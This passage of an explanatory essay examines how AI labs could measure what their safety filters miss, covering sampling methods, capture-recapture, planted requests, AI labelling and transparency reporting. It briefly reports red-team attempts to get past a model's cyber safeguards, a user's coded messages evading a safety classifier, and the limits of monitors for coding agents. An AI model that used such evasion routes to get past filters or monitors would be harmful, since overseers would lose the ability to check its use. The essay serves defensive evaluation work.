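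In this case, the test set predicted results in practice well. OpenAI could tell only because it had measured both. The random sample included responses that nobody had flagged or complained about, and GPT-4o served as a control group, which Meta lacked when it cut its enforcement in 2025.

OpenAI published the change in the prevalence of sycophancy but not the prevalence itself. A 69% drop could be from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%. Sycophancy is probably much more common than requests for help with a weapon, so a random sample of the same size might contain no weapon requests. But for more common violations, a lab could use the same method on conversations its safety filter let through.

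### What outside testers found

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. It never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one with the help of a weaker model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

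These results are stronger evidence than a saturated test set, because the testers were trying to make the safeguards fail. But the 6,500 requests weren't independent tests, since most were steps towards a few goals. Gray Swan's result is easier to interpret. Zero successes in 100 harmful questions suggests a true success rate of at most about 3%, at 95% confidence, but only for questions like the ones it chose, because they weren't a random sample of everything attackers might ask.

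A red team tests whether a determined attacker can get through the filter. Recall on real traffic is the share of all harmful requests that the filter stops. Most of those requests probably come from people who make little effort to hide what they want, so a filter could stop 99.9% of them and still fail against one skilled attacker. It could also resist every skilled attacker the lab hired while missing plain requests in a language the testers didn't try. Failing against a skilled attacker matters more for the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, while missing plain requests probably matters more for common ones, such as scams.

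### Why user reports reveal so little about chatbots

No other user sees a private conversation with a chatbot, and a user who gets help with a scam has no reason to report it. If the filter blocks the request, there is no harmful answer to report. The scam's victims may never learn that the scammer used a chatbot.

This makes a proactive rate almost meaningless for private chats. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests and only one leads to an upheld report. The proactive rate is 99.8% if the filter catches 500 of the others, and still 98% if it catches only 50.

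User reports are more useful for the parts of a chatbot service that other people can see. OpenAI lets users publish custom versions of ChatGPT, share links to conversations and post on its forums, and strangers can find and report any of these. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that shared content has few problems, but it isn't evidence about private conversations, because strangers can't see them.

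Conversations about suicide or eating disorders are a partial exception, because the user is also the person at risk. The user may later report an answer, or a parent may find it and report it. These reports work as a check only if the company deals with them. OpenAI promises on its moderation page to tell people whether it takes action on their report.

In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. Two weeks later they had received one reply, with no indication of which report it was about, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have reviewed the other 19 without replying, and the test was small, using one account on one day, but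 a real 13-year-old who got so few replies would probably stop reporting.

User feedback on chatbots is also lopsided. People whose harmless requests get blocked notice and complain, as many Fable 5 users did, while those who get a harmful answer they wanted stay silent. A lab that adjusted its filter only in response to complaints would keep making it more permissive, and complaints would fall as it did. It would need separate data on missed violations to know when to stop.

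In March 2026, OpenAI said that the monitor checking its internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had independently reported. This claim has a similar problem. Employees report only what they notice, so the comparison leaves out problems that both they and the monitor missed. If there were 100 problems, and employees reported five while the monitor caught those five and 15 others, the claim would be true but the monitor's recall would be 20%. The comparison was still worth making, because any reported problem that the monitor had missed would have revealed a gap.

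### Detecting misuse and preventing harm

Even an accurate count of detected misuse doesn't measure how much harm a lab prevented. When Fable 5's classifier fires in an app, the request goes to a weaker model, which may answer it. Anthropic says that for cyber requests, this leaves Fable 5.1 no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. That is a reasonable aim, but what the attacker gets then depends on Opus 4.8 and its safeguards. A count of fallbacks would include both requests the second model refused and requests it answered in full.

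Banning an account has similar limits. The person may open another account or switch to a different company's model, in which case the ban adds one to the lab's total but may have delayed them by only a few minutes. Someone who opens five accounts and loses all of them counts as five bans. A lab could learn more by estimating how many banned users come back and how soon it finds them again.

In the most serious cases, such as when a user appears to be planning violence, closing the account stops the model from helping but doesn't protect the intended victims. The lab then has to decide whether it knows enough to contact the police, and that decision may matter more than the classifier's recall.

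Neither OpenAI's summary page nor Anthropic's gives the number of users whom the company reported to the police on its own initiative over threats of violence. OpenAI's page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but those came from governments. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans does not separate people planning an attack from people who logged in from an unsupported country.

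## How can a lab estimate what its filter misses?

A lab can have people check everything its safety filter flags, but not everything the filter lets through, so the lab has to estimate how many violations the filter misses. It can do this by labelling a sample of unflagged conversations, or by testing the filter on violations that the lab found by other means or wrote itself.

### Labelling a random sample

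Suppose that in one month a filter flags 10,000 conversations and lets 10 million through. Reviewers check the flagged ones and confirm that 9,000 are violations. They then label 10,000 of the unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find three violations. The calculation is:

missed violations = unflagged conversations × violations found ÷ conversations labelled = 10,000,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 3,000

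recall = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 3,000) = 75%

Another sample of the same size could easily contain one violation or seven. The 95% interval for the number of missed violations runs from about 620 to 8,800, so recall could be anywhere from 51% to 94%.

If the reviewers find nothing, the formula gives zero missed violations and a recall of 100%, which is too optimistic. When a share p of conversations is violating, the chance that a sample of n contains no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 3 ÷ n is the upper limit on p at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a clean sample of 10,000, the limit is three in 10,000, or 3,000 missed violations among the 10 million, which would mean a recall of 75%.

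Larger samples make the estimate more precise, but violations are so rare that a lab needs many labels. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% probability, a lab needs about 9,500 labels if one unflagged conversation in 100 contains a violation and about 96,000 if one in 1,000 does, according to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* by Wei, Zufall and Jia. By the same formula, the lab in the example needs about 320,000 labels. Labeling at one minute per conversation would take more than 5,300 hours and would narrow the range for recall to between 71% and 79%.

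Small counts cause the same problem in real studies. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), reviewers labelled 4,800 conversations between programmers that a language model had classed as non-toxic, and found four toxic ones. That is a rate of 0.083%, with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%, so the top of the range is about nine times the bottom. The four cases were still useful, because three involved a dispute over a request or code change that somebody had closed without resolving it, and a developer could look for more conversations of that kind.

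Random sampling's big advantage over the alternatives is that it can turn up kinds of violation nobody thought to look for. It requires the lab to sample from all unflagged traffic and the reviewers to label correctly. As with prevalence estimates, a few harmless conversations wrongly labelled as violations would badly distort the result, but so few conversations are labelled as violations that the lab can have several experts recheck each one. It's much harder to catch violations that the reviewers overlooked.

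Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has tried random sampling on real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work for the company, reports on a sample of 600 from a set of 20,000. Clinicians labelled them without knowing what the company's automated systems had decided, and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. Ash had offered crisis resources, such as a hotline number, in all six.

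By the rule of three, the paper puts the share of conversations in which Ash failed to do this at no more than 0.5%. That limit is weak because only about 1% of the conversations involved such a risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean that Ash failed in half of those. Ash succeeded in all six, which gives a 95% interval of 54% to 100% for its success rate. This interval better reflects how little can be inferred from the sample.

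### Sampling by classifier score

A random sample spends nearly all its labels on conversations that are plainly harmless. A lab can do better by sorting unflagged conversations into bands by classifier score and labelling a random sample from each band. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The estimate adds up the bands:

missed violations = sum over all bands of (conversations in the band × share of its labelled sample that is violating)

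Wei and colleagues recommend this estimator. The scores only determine which conversations people label, and the estimator weights each band by its real size, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Here is how the lab might divide its 10,000 labels, with invented results and a threshold of 0.9:

| Classifier score | Unflagged conversations | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated missed violations |
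|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 615 | 2,050 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 190,000 | 3,000 | 15 | 950 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,800,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 630 | 3,000 |

With the same number of labels, the lab now finds 630 violations instead of three. If the lowest band really contains none, the lab has missed about 2,500 to 3,500 violations, and recall is between 72% and 78%.

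But the lab can't assume that the lowest band is empty. By the rule of three, even though the 4,000 sampled conversations contained no violations, the band's 9.8 million could contain up to 7,350. Adding those to the other 3,000 missed violations would lower recall to 47%. One violation found in this band's sample would have added 2,450 to the estimate, while each one found in the top band's sample adds about three.

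Shrinking that uncertainty requires labeling many more low-scoring conversations, and among those conversations stratified sampling is no more efficient than random sampling. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, mentions the same difficulty with very large low-score groups. The paper does not weight its samples by group size. An unweighted sample can work for comparing classifiers, but it can't give the total number of missed violations.

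Violations that score near zero are the most worrying. Lowering the threshold slightly may be enough to catch a violation that scores just below it, but one that scores 0.01 may be in a language the classifier handles badly or use a trick that wasn't in its training data.

The most efficient way to divide the labels among bands is to give more to bands that are large or that contain a real mixture of violating and harmless items. The number of labels for a band should be proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p)), where N is the number of items in the band and p is the share that is violating. The lab doesn't know p in advance, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each band. They also add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, because otherwise a band whose pilot contained no violations would get no further labels.

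Wei and colleagues tested the method on their keyword filter for news comments, whose true recall was 33%. About 4.1% of the comments that the filter left up were toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% of its true value puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. Random sampling would require about 2,250 labels for that precision, and stratified sampling cut the number by up to half.

They then applied it to personal attacks in comments on six Reddit forums in December 2022. Volunteer moderators run these forums, so recall describes their moderation as a whole, not just a classifier. The last two columns show how many labels each method would need to get within 20% of the true rate.

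| Forum | Attacks among remaining comments | Estimated recall | Labels, random | Labels, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 12.9% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 15.0% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 40.7% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

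Stratified sampling needed 15% to 42% fewer labels, even though the model that scored the comments was trained on a different forum. The recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. This probably inflates the figure for r/legaladvice most, since its moderators also remove many comments for being off topic.

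The published intervals for these figures also seem too narrow. Each estimate rests on 400 labelled comments, and for r/legaladvice the equivalent of only six were attacks. The paper gives that forum a recall of 81% to 86%. But if it takes about 5,000 labels to get within 20% of the true rate, 400 labels should leave a margin of about two-thirds either way, which would put recall between roughly 77% and 94%. Even this wider margin is far too small to explain the gap between r/politics and r/legaladvice.

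An AI lab's rarest harms are even harder to estimate than attacks on these forums because they are less common. Among the comments that stayed up on r/legaladvice, 150 in every 10,000 were attacks. The lab in the example has three violations in every 10,000 unflagged conversations, and requests for help with a weapon could be rarer still.

Pinterest estimates prevalence with a smoother version of the same idea, described by Dobi and colleagues. Each item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its views and its risk score. The calculation corrects for this by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be sampled. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. In three policy areas, using the scores increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

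However, a company can rely too much on the scores. In the researchers' simulation, selecting items in proportion to their scores narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with proportional selection, because the few low-scoring items in the sample had very large weights. Less accurate scores left the estimate almost unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63%. A lab could copy this method fairly directly, leaving out the views because a private conversation has only one user.

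### Comparing two ways of finding violations

Biologists can estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If 60% of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about 60% of all the animals. This method is called capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

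A lab could treat its classifier's flags as the first catch and valid user reports as the second:

estimated recall = valid reports that the classifier also flagged ÷ all valid reports

If users file 200 valid reports and the classifier had independently flagged 120 of those conversations, its estimated recall is 60%. If it made 9,000 correct flags in total, that recall implies about 15,000 violations, of which it missed about 6,000. The lab needs only 200 labels, and the 95% interval for recall is fairly narrow, from 53% to 67%.

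The interval covers only the luck of the draw, though. The formula assumes that the classifier is as likely to flag a violation that users report as one they don't. In practice, both tend to notice the blatant cases. Suppose there are 1,000 blatant violations and 1,000 subtle ones:

| | Classifier flags | Users report | Reported and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 blatant violations | 900 | 100 | 90 |
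| 1,000 subtle violations | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 91 |

The classifier catches half of all violations, but it flagged 91 of the 110 that users reported, so estimating its recall from those reports gives 83%. Among easy cases, and also among hard ones, whether a user reports a violation is independent of whether the classifier flags it. The whole error comes from mixing the two groups, so collecting more reports wouldn't reduce it.

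Epidemiologists run into the same bias when they compare lists of patients to estimate how many cases go unreported. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compared official notifications with laboratory records. It warns that doctors are more likely to notify severe cases, and that this kind of overlap between sources makes notification look more complete than it is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can check whether any two depend on each other. A third source would also help a lab, but comparing sources can't reveal violations too subtle for any of the three to catch.

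Agarwal and colleagues rejected capture-recapture for a related task, estimating wrongful removals from the overlap between audits and appeals. Obvious mistakes are more likely both to be appealed and to stand out in an audit, and the paper calls the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness". Confirmed reports of misses still put a ceiling on recall. For the lab with 9,000 correct flags, 474 confirmed misses would be enough to rule out a recall of 95%.

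If a filter blocks requests immediately, every valid report concerns a violation that the filter missed. The overlap between the reports and the filter's detections is therefore zero, and so is the estimated recall, even if the filter is excellent.

A lab can restore the overlap by scoring some traffic without acting on the scores. The natural time is before it switches on a new classifier, when it can record what the classifier would have flagged and compare that with incoming reports. This is reasonable for spam or mild insults, but it would be reckless for biological weapons if it meant letting through requests the lab would otherwise have blocked.

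For serious harms, the lab can keep the filter blocking while it runs a second detector over all requests, including the blocked ones. People then check what the second detector flags, and the lab counts how many of the confirmed violations the filter also caught. The estimate's accuracy depends on how independent the second detector is from the filter, because a detector trained on the filter's decisions would miss much of what the filter misses.

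Ash's developers used a second detector of this kind to check Ash's safety classifier, which is separate from the model that talks to users. Stamatis and colleagues also had a language model judge screen the 20,000 conversations, and it flagged 800. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. The classifier's recall among the conversations that the judge flagged was therefore at most 85%, which assumes that all 456 of its catches were real.

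The random sample of 600 suggests that the classifier's recall was lower. Six real cases in 600 imply about 200 in the full 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those, it caught at most about 60%, though an estimate based on only six cases is uncertain and the figure could be as high as 80%. The paper doesn't make this calculation and focuses on whether users got help. In 77 of the 80 known misses, the chatbot itself offered crisis resources.

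### Planting known violations

A lab can write its own violating requests and send them through the product as if they came from ordinary users. If the filter catches 180 of 200 planted requests, its recall on those requests is 90%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 94%. The lab already knows these requests are violations, so it doesn't have to label any traffic, and it can test harms that are too rare to measure with a random sample.

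Planted requests also test the whole system, not just the classifier. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations, but the automated quality check did not mark any of the conversations as failed.

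The language model behind the check had described many of these problems in its notes. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in order confirmation or the cart's contents. But its scoring form had no category for such faults, so it recorded 113 of them under "brand voice". The company also hadn't connected the scores to the part of the system that marked conversations as failed. A few planted defects would probably have exposed both problems on the first day. Testing the language model alone could have made the system look much better than it was.

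The weakness of planted tests is that recall depends on the mix of violations. If a filter catches 95% of direct requests and 30% of requests disguised as fiction, its overall recall is:

recall = share of direct requests × 95% + share of disguised requests × 30%

Suppose a filter catches 95% of direct violating requests and 30% of disguised ones. Its recall is 88.5% on a test set with nine direct requests for every disguised one, but only 56% on real traffic if 60% of the real violations are disguised. The lab can publish recall for each type, but it can't calculate the overall figure without knowing the real mix. It can't learn the mix from the violations the filter caught, because disguised requests are under-represented among them.

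Filters can also do worse on new examples of a type they supposedly handle. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety classifiers on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. The classifier that did best on the published prompts scored 91.0% on them and 33.8% on the new ones. It may have seen the published prompts in training, but the new ones were also harder because they hid the harmful request in surrounding context, so memorisation may explain only part of the drop. Neither score measures the classifier's recall on real traffic.

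A threshold chosen on one dataset may not give the same recall on another. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), researchers set a detector's threshold to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% on the test data. A lab that reported the 80% target without measuring recall on the test data would have overstated it by 12 percentage points.

Real users also say things that test writers are unlikely to invent. One Ash user made up a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours stood for how close they were to acting. Once the user wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't flag the messages, though the chatbot still interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Meanwhile, Ash and all the general-purpose models in the comparison scored close to 100% on two published safety tests.

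Red teaming goes further than a fixed set of planted requests because the testers change their approach when the filter stops them. Their success rate doesn't measure recall, but the lab can turn each successful attack into a set of similar planted requests and run them again after every update. The lab would then know whether it had fixed the gaps it knew about, but would still need a sample of real traffic to look for others.

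### Letting AI do the labelling

Language models make it practical to label large samples. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, so it could produce the 320,000 labels in the earlier example in under eight hours. The lab could also label many more low-scoring conversations, where stratified sampling is weakest.

The labelling model may overlook the same violations as the filter. Suppose it catches 90% of violations in general but only 30% of those that the filter missed. The lab would then estimate about 900 violations in the unflagged traffic instead of 3,000, and a recall of 91% instead of 75%. Labelling more conversations would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

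Language models do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The paper converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

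independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. If a lab had all three models label its traffic, their agreement would be much less reassuring than the lab might expect. Choosing between two answers differs from spotting a violation, so the exact figures may not apply to that task. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.60, on a second set of comparisons about safety.

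It isn't clear how much a lab gains by using another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models that share a developer or underlying architecture, which is a good reason not to use a model closely related to the filter. However, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Google models (0.40).

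Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one, which anyone can download, reduced the correlation between their errors to 0.07. The smaller models were much less accurate, so a lab would have to accept more errors to make them more independent. Even a different type of system may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model.

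Human reviewers can check the labelling model's false alarms more easily than its misses. Violations in unflagged traffic are rare, so people can review everything the model finds and discard the false alarms. To find what it missed, they would have to label conversations that neither the filter nor the model flagged, and the rule of three applies again. In the Ash study, the judge caught all six cases that clinicians had found in the random sample, but a result based on six cases is consistent with a recall as low as 54%.

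Statistical corrections for labelling mistakes don't solve this, since they require a good estimate of the labelling model's recall. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that they also become unstable when the model is weak, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate if the model finds nothing. AI labels are most trustworthy as a lower limit on what the filter misses. If the model finds 900 distinct violations that the filter missed, and people confirm them, then the filter missed at least 900 and its recall is at most 91%.

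### Privacy and deleted conversations

All these methods except planted tests require a person or a model to read private conversations that the filter did not flag. Almost all of these conversations will be harmless, and some will concern a user's health, marriage or job. A lab may have promised not to read them, or may delete them before anyone can.

Slingshot AI used only conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these people may differ from other users, for example in how distressed they are or how much they trust the company. The problem would be worse in a study of deliberate misuse, because someone planning a fraud has a strong reason to refuse.

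Leaving out even a minority of the traffic can change the result a lot. Suppose the lab can't sample 2 million of its 10 million unflagged conversations. From a sample of the other 8 million, it estimates three violations per 10,000, or 2,400 in total. If the rate is the same in the excluded 2 million, recall is still 75%. If violations are ten times as common there, those conversations contain another 6,000, and recall is 52%. The lab can't tell from its sample which is true, so it should at least state what share of its traffic the estimate covers.

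A lab could reduce the intrusion by removing identifying details, limiting who can see the sample and deleting it after a set period. Pinterest keeps its samples in restricted tables with retention limits and never uses the labels to act against content or users. An AI lab would find it hard to adopt that last rule in full, because it could hardly ignore a credible plan to kill someone if a reviewer found one. It would need to decide beforehand which findings justify action and tell users about the exception.

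Deletion also affects which method a lab can use. If a lab deletes conversations after 30 days, it has to draw and label its random sample within that time, and it can't relabel old conversations when its rules change. User reports may arrive after the text is deleted, but the lab can still use them for capture-recapture if the user supplies the conversation and the lab has kept a record of the filter's decision. If the lab can't store text at all, a language model could label each sampled conversation as it happens and save only the label and the filter's score. People couldn't check those labels later, so the lab would have to test the labelling model on conversations from users who had agreed to a review, and assume that it makes the same mistakes on other users' conversations.

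## What should AI labs report instead?

For each kind of harm, an AI lab should publish how common it is, how much of it the safety filter catches and how often the filter blocks people who did nothing wrong. The lab should also explain how it measured each figure. These rates are useful for common harms such as scams, but requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that a lab may never find one. For those, the results of serious attempts to get past the filter are more useful than rates.

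### What reformers want from platforms

Most existing proposals concern social media, but labs could reuse much of them. Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, separates operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics count what a system did, such as the posts it blocked. Evaluation metrics, which include precision, recall and prevalence, also require people to judge whether the system was right. By this definition the proactive rate is operational, because a company can calculate it from its logs without reviewing any posts again. The ban totals that AI labs publish are operational too.

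The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that fights antisemitism, reviewed nine social media companies in *Platform Transparency Reports*. It objected to "numerators without denominators". For example, Meta reported acting on 750,000 pieces of organised hate on Facebook in one quarter of 2023, which could have been most of the organised hate there or a small fraction. ADL also wants companies to report appeals separately for content they found themselves and content that users reported. If users won far more appeals in the first group, classifier errors would be the likely cause.

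In *Metrics & Transparency* (2021), the Integrity Institute, whose members have worked on safety inside technology companies, calls prevalence figures inadequate on their own. Allen (2023) argues in *Meaningful Platform Transparency* that prevalence is the most useful measure inside a company for setting goals and comparing versions of a product, but that the public can't tell whether a prevalence of 0.02% is good or bad. Allen thinks people care more about how many users saw violating content, how often each of them saw it and whether the platform's algorithm recommended it. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the last might be whether the user asked for something harmful or the model brought it up.

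The table compares these two lists with the EU's reporting templates, which set out what companies must publish under the DSA.

| Measure | ADL | Integrity Institute | EU templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or a similar measure of exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposures per person | No | Yes | No |
| Recall and precision | No | No | Yes |
| Time to action | Yes | Optional | For user notices |
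| Outcomes of appeals | Yes | No | Yes |

Neither campaigning organisation asks for recall or precision, the measures that best describe a filter. Leaving them out makes some sense for social media, where outsiders mostly want to know what people see. But a lab's filter is supposed to stop particular requests, so it's natural to ask what share of them it stops.

### What the law requires so far

Davy argues that the DSA asks for the wrong metrics because of how the EU chose them. In a 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published, and the final requirements were very similar. Regulators could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If they started from what labs publish now, they would get a lot of ban totals.

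The templates go further than Davy suggests, though. The European Commission requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system and explain how they calculated them. It also asks for a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that go to violating content. But companies enter this figure in a free-text field of up to 5,000 characters, so researchers can't easily compare it across companies.

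The instructions for recall are worse because the Commission asks for recall "for automatically removed content", which contains no missed violations. The Commission also doesn't specify what sample to use. This may be part of why some platforms reported a recall that seems to leave out every violation they hadn't noticed.

Microsoft's reporting on Bing suggests how the rules may work for a chatbot. Bing already reports as a very large online search engine, the category that ChatGPT joined in August 2026. Microsoft states in its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 that it tracks precision, recall, "under blocking and over blocking" for the classifiers that screen users' prompts, but it doesn't publish any of the results. It reports 1,817 appeals about its image and video generators, but not how many succeeded.

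Microsoft argues that its generative AI features generally don't carry out "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users don't supply the answers and Bing doesn't host them. If regulators accept the same argument for ChatGPT, OpenAI might not have to report the accuracy of its filters on private conversations. It would still have to assess the risks of its service, and Davy suggests using those risk assessments to get evaluation metrics from the largest companies.

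Laws written specifically for AI require less detail about filters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers describe their safeguards to the EU's AI Office but make much less public. None of these requires every lab to publish a standard recall or precision figure for its filters.

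Voluntary schemes have the same gap. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is OpenAI's response to an international questionnaire for AI developers. One question is whether the developer uses quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats, which a lab could answer in full without reporting any numbers.

### A reporting table for one harm

A lab could instead publish a table like the one below, which uses invented numbers for requests for help with scams. It covers one quarter in which users had 100 million conversations and the filter screened 90 million of them. All rows except the coverage row describe only the screened conversations. A violation is a conversation in which the user asks for help that the lab's rules on scams forbid.

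| Measure | Invented result | Decision it informs | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence before filtering | 0.050% of conversations (0.046% to 0.054%) | How much effort this harm deserves | Narrow the definition of a scam |
| Prevalence after filtering | 0.015% (0.011% to 0.019%) | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Count only the violations it later found |
| Recall | 70% (64% to 77%), from a stratified sample of 150,000 unflagged conversations | Whether to improve the classifier or lower its threshold | Sample only flagged conversations |
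| Precision | 75% | Whether one flag is enough to ban someone | Add easy cases such as copied spam |
| False positive rate | 0.012% of harmless conversations | Whether the filter is too strict | Average over users who never discuss fraud |
| Share of traffic covered | 90% | Where to extend the filter | Leave exempt products out of the total |
| Time from first violation to ban | Median 9 hours; slowest tenth over 12 days | How many reviewers to hire | Leave out the slowest cases |
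| Severity of what got through | Model refused 60%, gave minor help in 35% and serious help in 5% | Which failures to fix first | Call serious help minor |
| Reports from outside the lab | 2,000 received; about 600 valid; 450 of those upheld | Whether the reporting system works | Reject valid reports |
| Proactive rate | 98.9% | How much enforcement depends on reports | Uphold fewer reports |
| Appeals against bans | 900 appeals from 6,000 bans; 180 succeeded | Whether the appeals process works | Make appealing difficult |

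The ranges are 95% intervals that account only for random sampling error. The lab should also report how often its reviewers disagreed and whether people or a model did the labelling.

A reader could work out from the table that users asked for forbidden help in about 45,000 of the screened conversations. The filter caught 31,500 of these and let 13,500 through. The model refused 8,100 of those, so users got some help in the other 5,400, including serious help in about 675. Those 675 conversations are the lab's most urgent problem, and a reader couldn't have learned about them from either the 70% or the 98.9%.

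The reader could also check the figures against each other. Recall should equal the proportion by which filtering reduces prevalence, and a fall from 0.050% to 0.015% is a 70% reduction. Similarly, 31,500 correct flags at 75% precision imply 10,500 wrong ones, or 0.012% of the harmless conversations. A lab that inflated one figure would have to change others to match.

Suppose the lab narrows its definition of a scam so that 10,000 of the conversations it let through no longer count as violations. Recall rises from 70% to 90%, but prevalence before filtering falls from 0.050% to 0.039%. A better classifier would have raised recall without lowering prevalence, because it wouldn't change how many people asked for help with scams. Readers who see recall rise and prevalence fall together have good reason to ask whether the definition changed, though prevalence could also fall because fewer scammers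 used the product.

Prevalence after filtering is easy to get wrong even without changing the rules. ADL's *What’s Wrong with Transparency Reporting (and How to Fix It)* quotes Twitter's claim that violating tweets accounted for less than 0.1% of all views in the second half of 2020. Twitter appears to have counted only the views of tweets it had removed. If so, the figure left out all views of violating tweets that stayed up.

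With a false positive rate of 0.012%, the filter flags about one in 8,600 harmless conversations. The rate could be much higher for people who work on fraud prevention. If they account for 90,000 of the harmless conversations and 9,000 of the wrong flags, the filter interrupts one in ten of those conversations. The lab should therefore publish a second false positive rate for harmless conversations about fraud.

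The coverage row matters because all the other rates leave out the 10 million conversations that the filter never screened. If scams are as common there as elsewhere, those conversations contain another 5,000 violations, and the lab's recall across all its traffic is 63%. Scams may be more common there, because scammers who know which products the lab exempts have a reason to use them. If they are four times as common, recall is 48%.

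This has happened with a far more serious harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers hadn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Those exchanges may all have been harmless, but the gap wouldn't have lowered a recall figure for the classifiers, because a lab can only measure a classifier's recall on traffic where it runs.

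Reported response times can also mislead. In its DSA filing for 2025, OpenAI gives the median time to act on user notices for each broad category of content, calculated as the unweighted median of the subcategories' medians. If three subcategories had medians of 1, 2 and 200 hours, the published figure would be 2 hours, even if nine in ten reports belonged to the slowest one. OpenAI discloses this method, so careful readers can allow for it, but a lab could avoid the problem by publishing the median over all notices, along with the time taken for the slowest tenth.

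### Where the proactive rate belongs

The proactive rate is still worth publishing if the lab also gives the number of valid reports and the share it upheld. In the example, the lab flagged 42,000 conversations itself and acted on 450 more after reports, for a proactive rate of 98.9%. If it had upheld only 50 of the 600 valid reports, the rate would have risen to 99.9%, but the share upheld would have fallen from 75% to 8%.

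The lab shouldn't be the only judge of which reports are valid, since it could declare the ones it rejected invalid. Outside reviewers could label a random sample of the rejected reports. The EU templates provide another check by requiring companies to count complaints from people whose notices they declined to act on. Reddit already publishes the share of user reports that were actionable, and ADL found that none of the other eight companies it reviewed did so.

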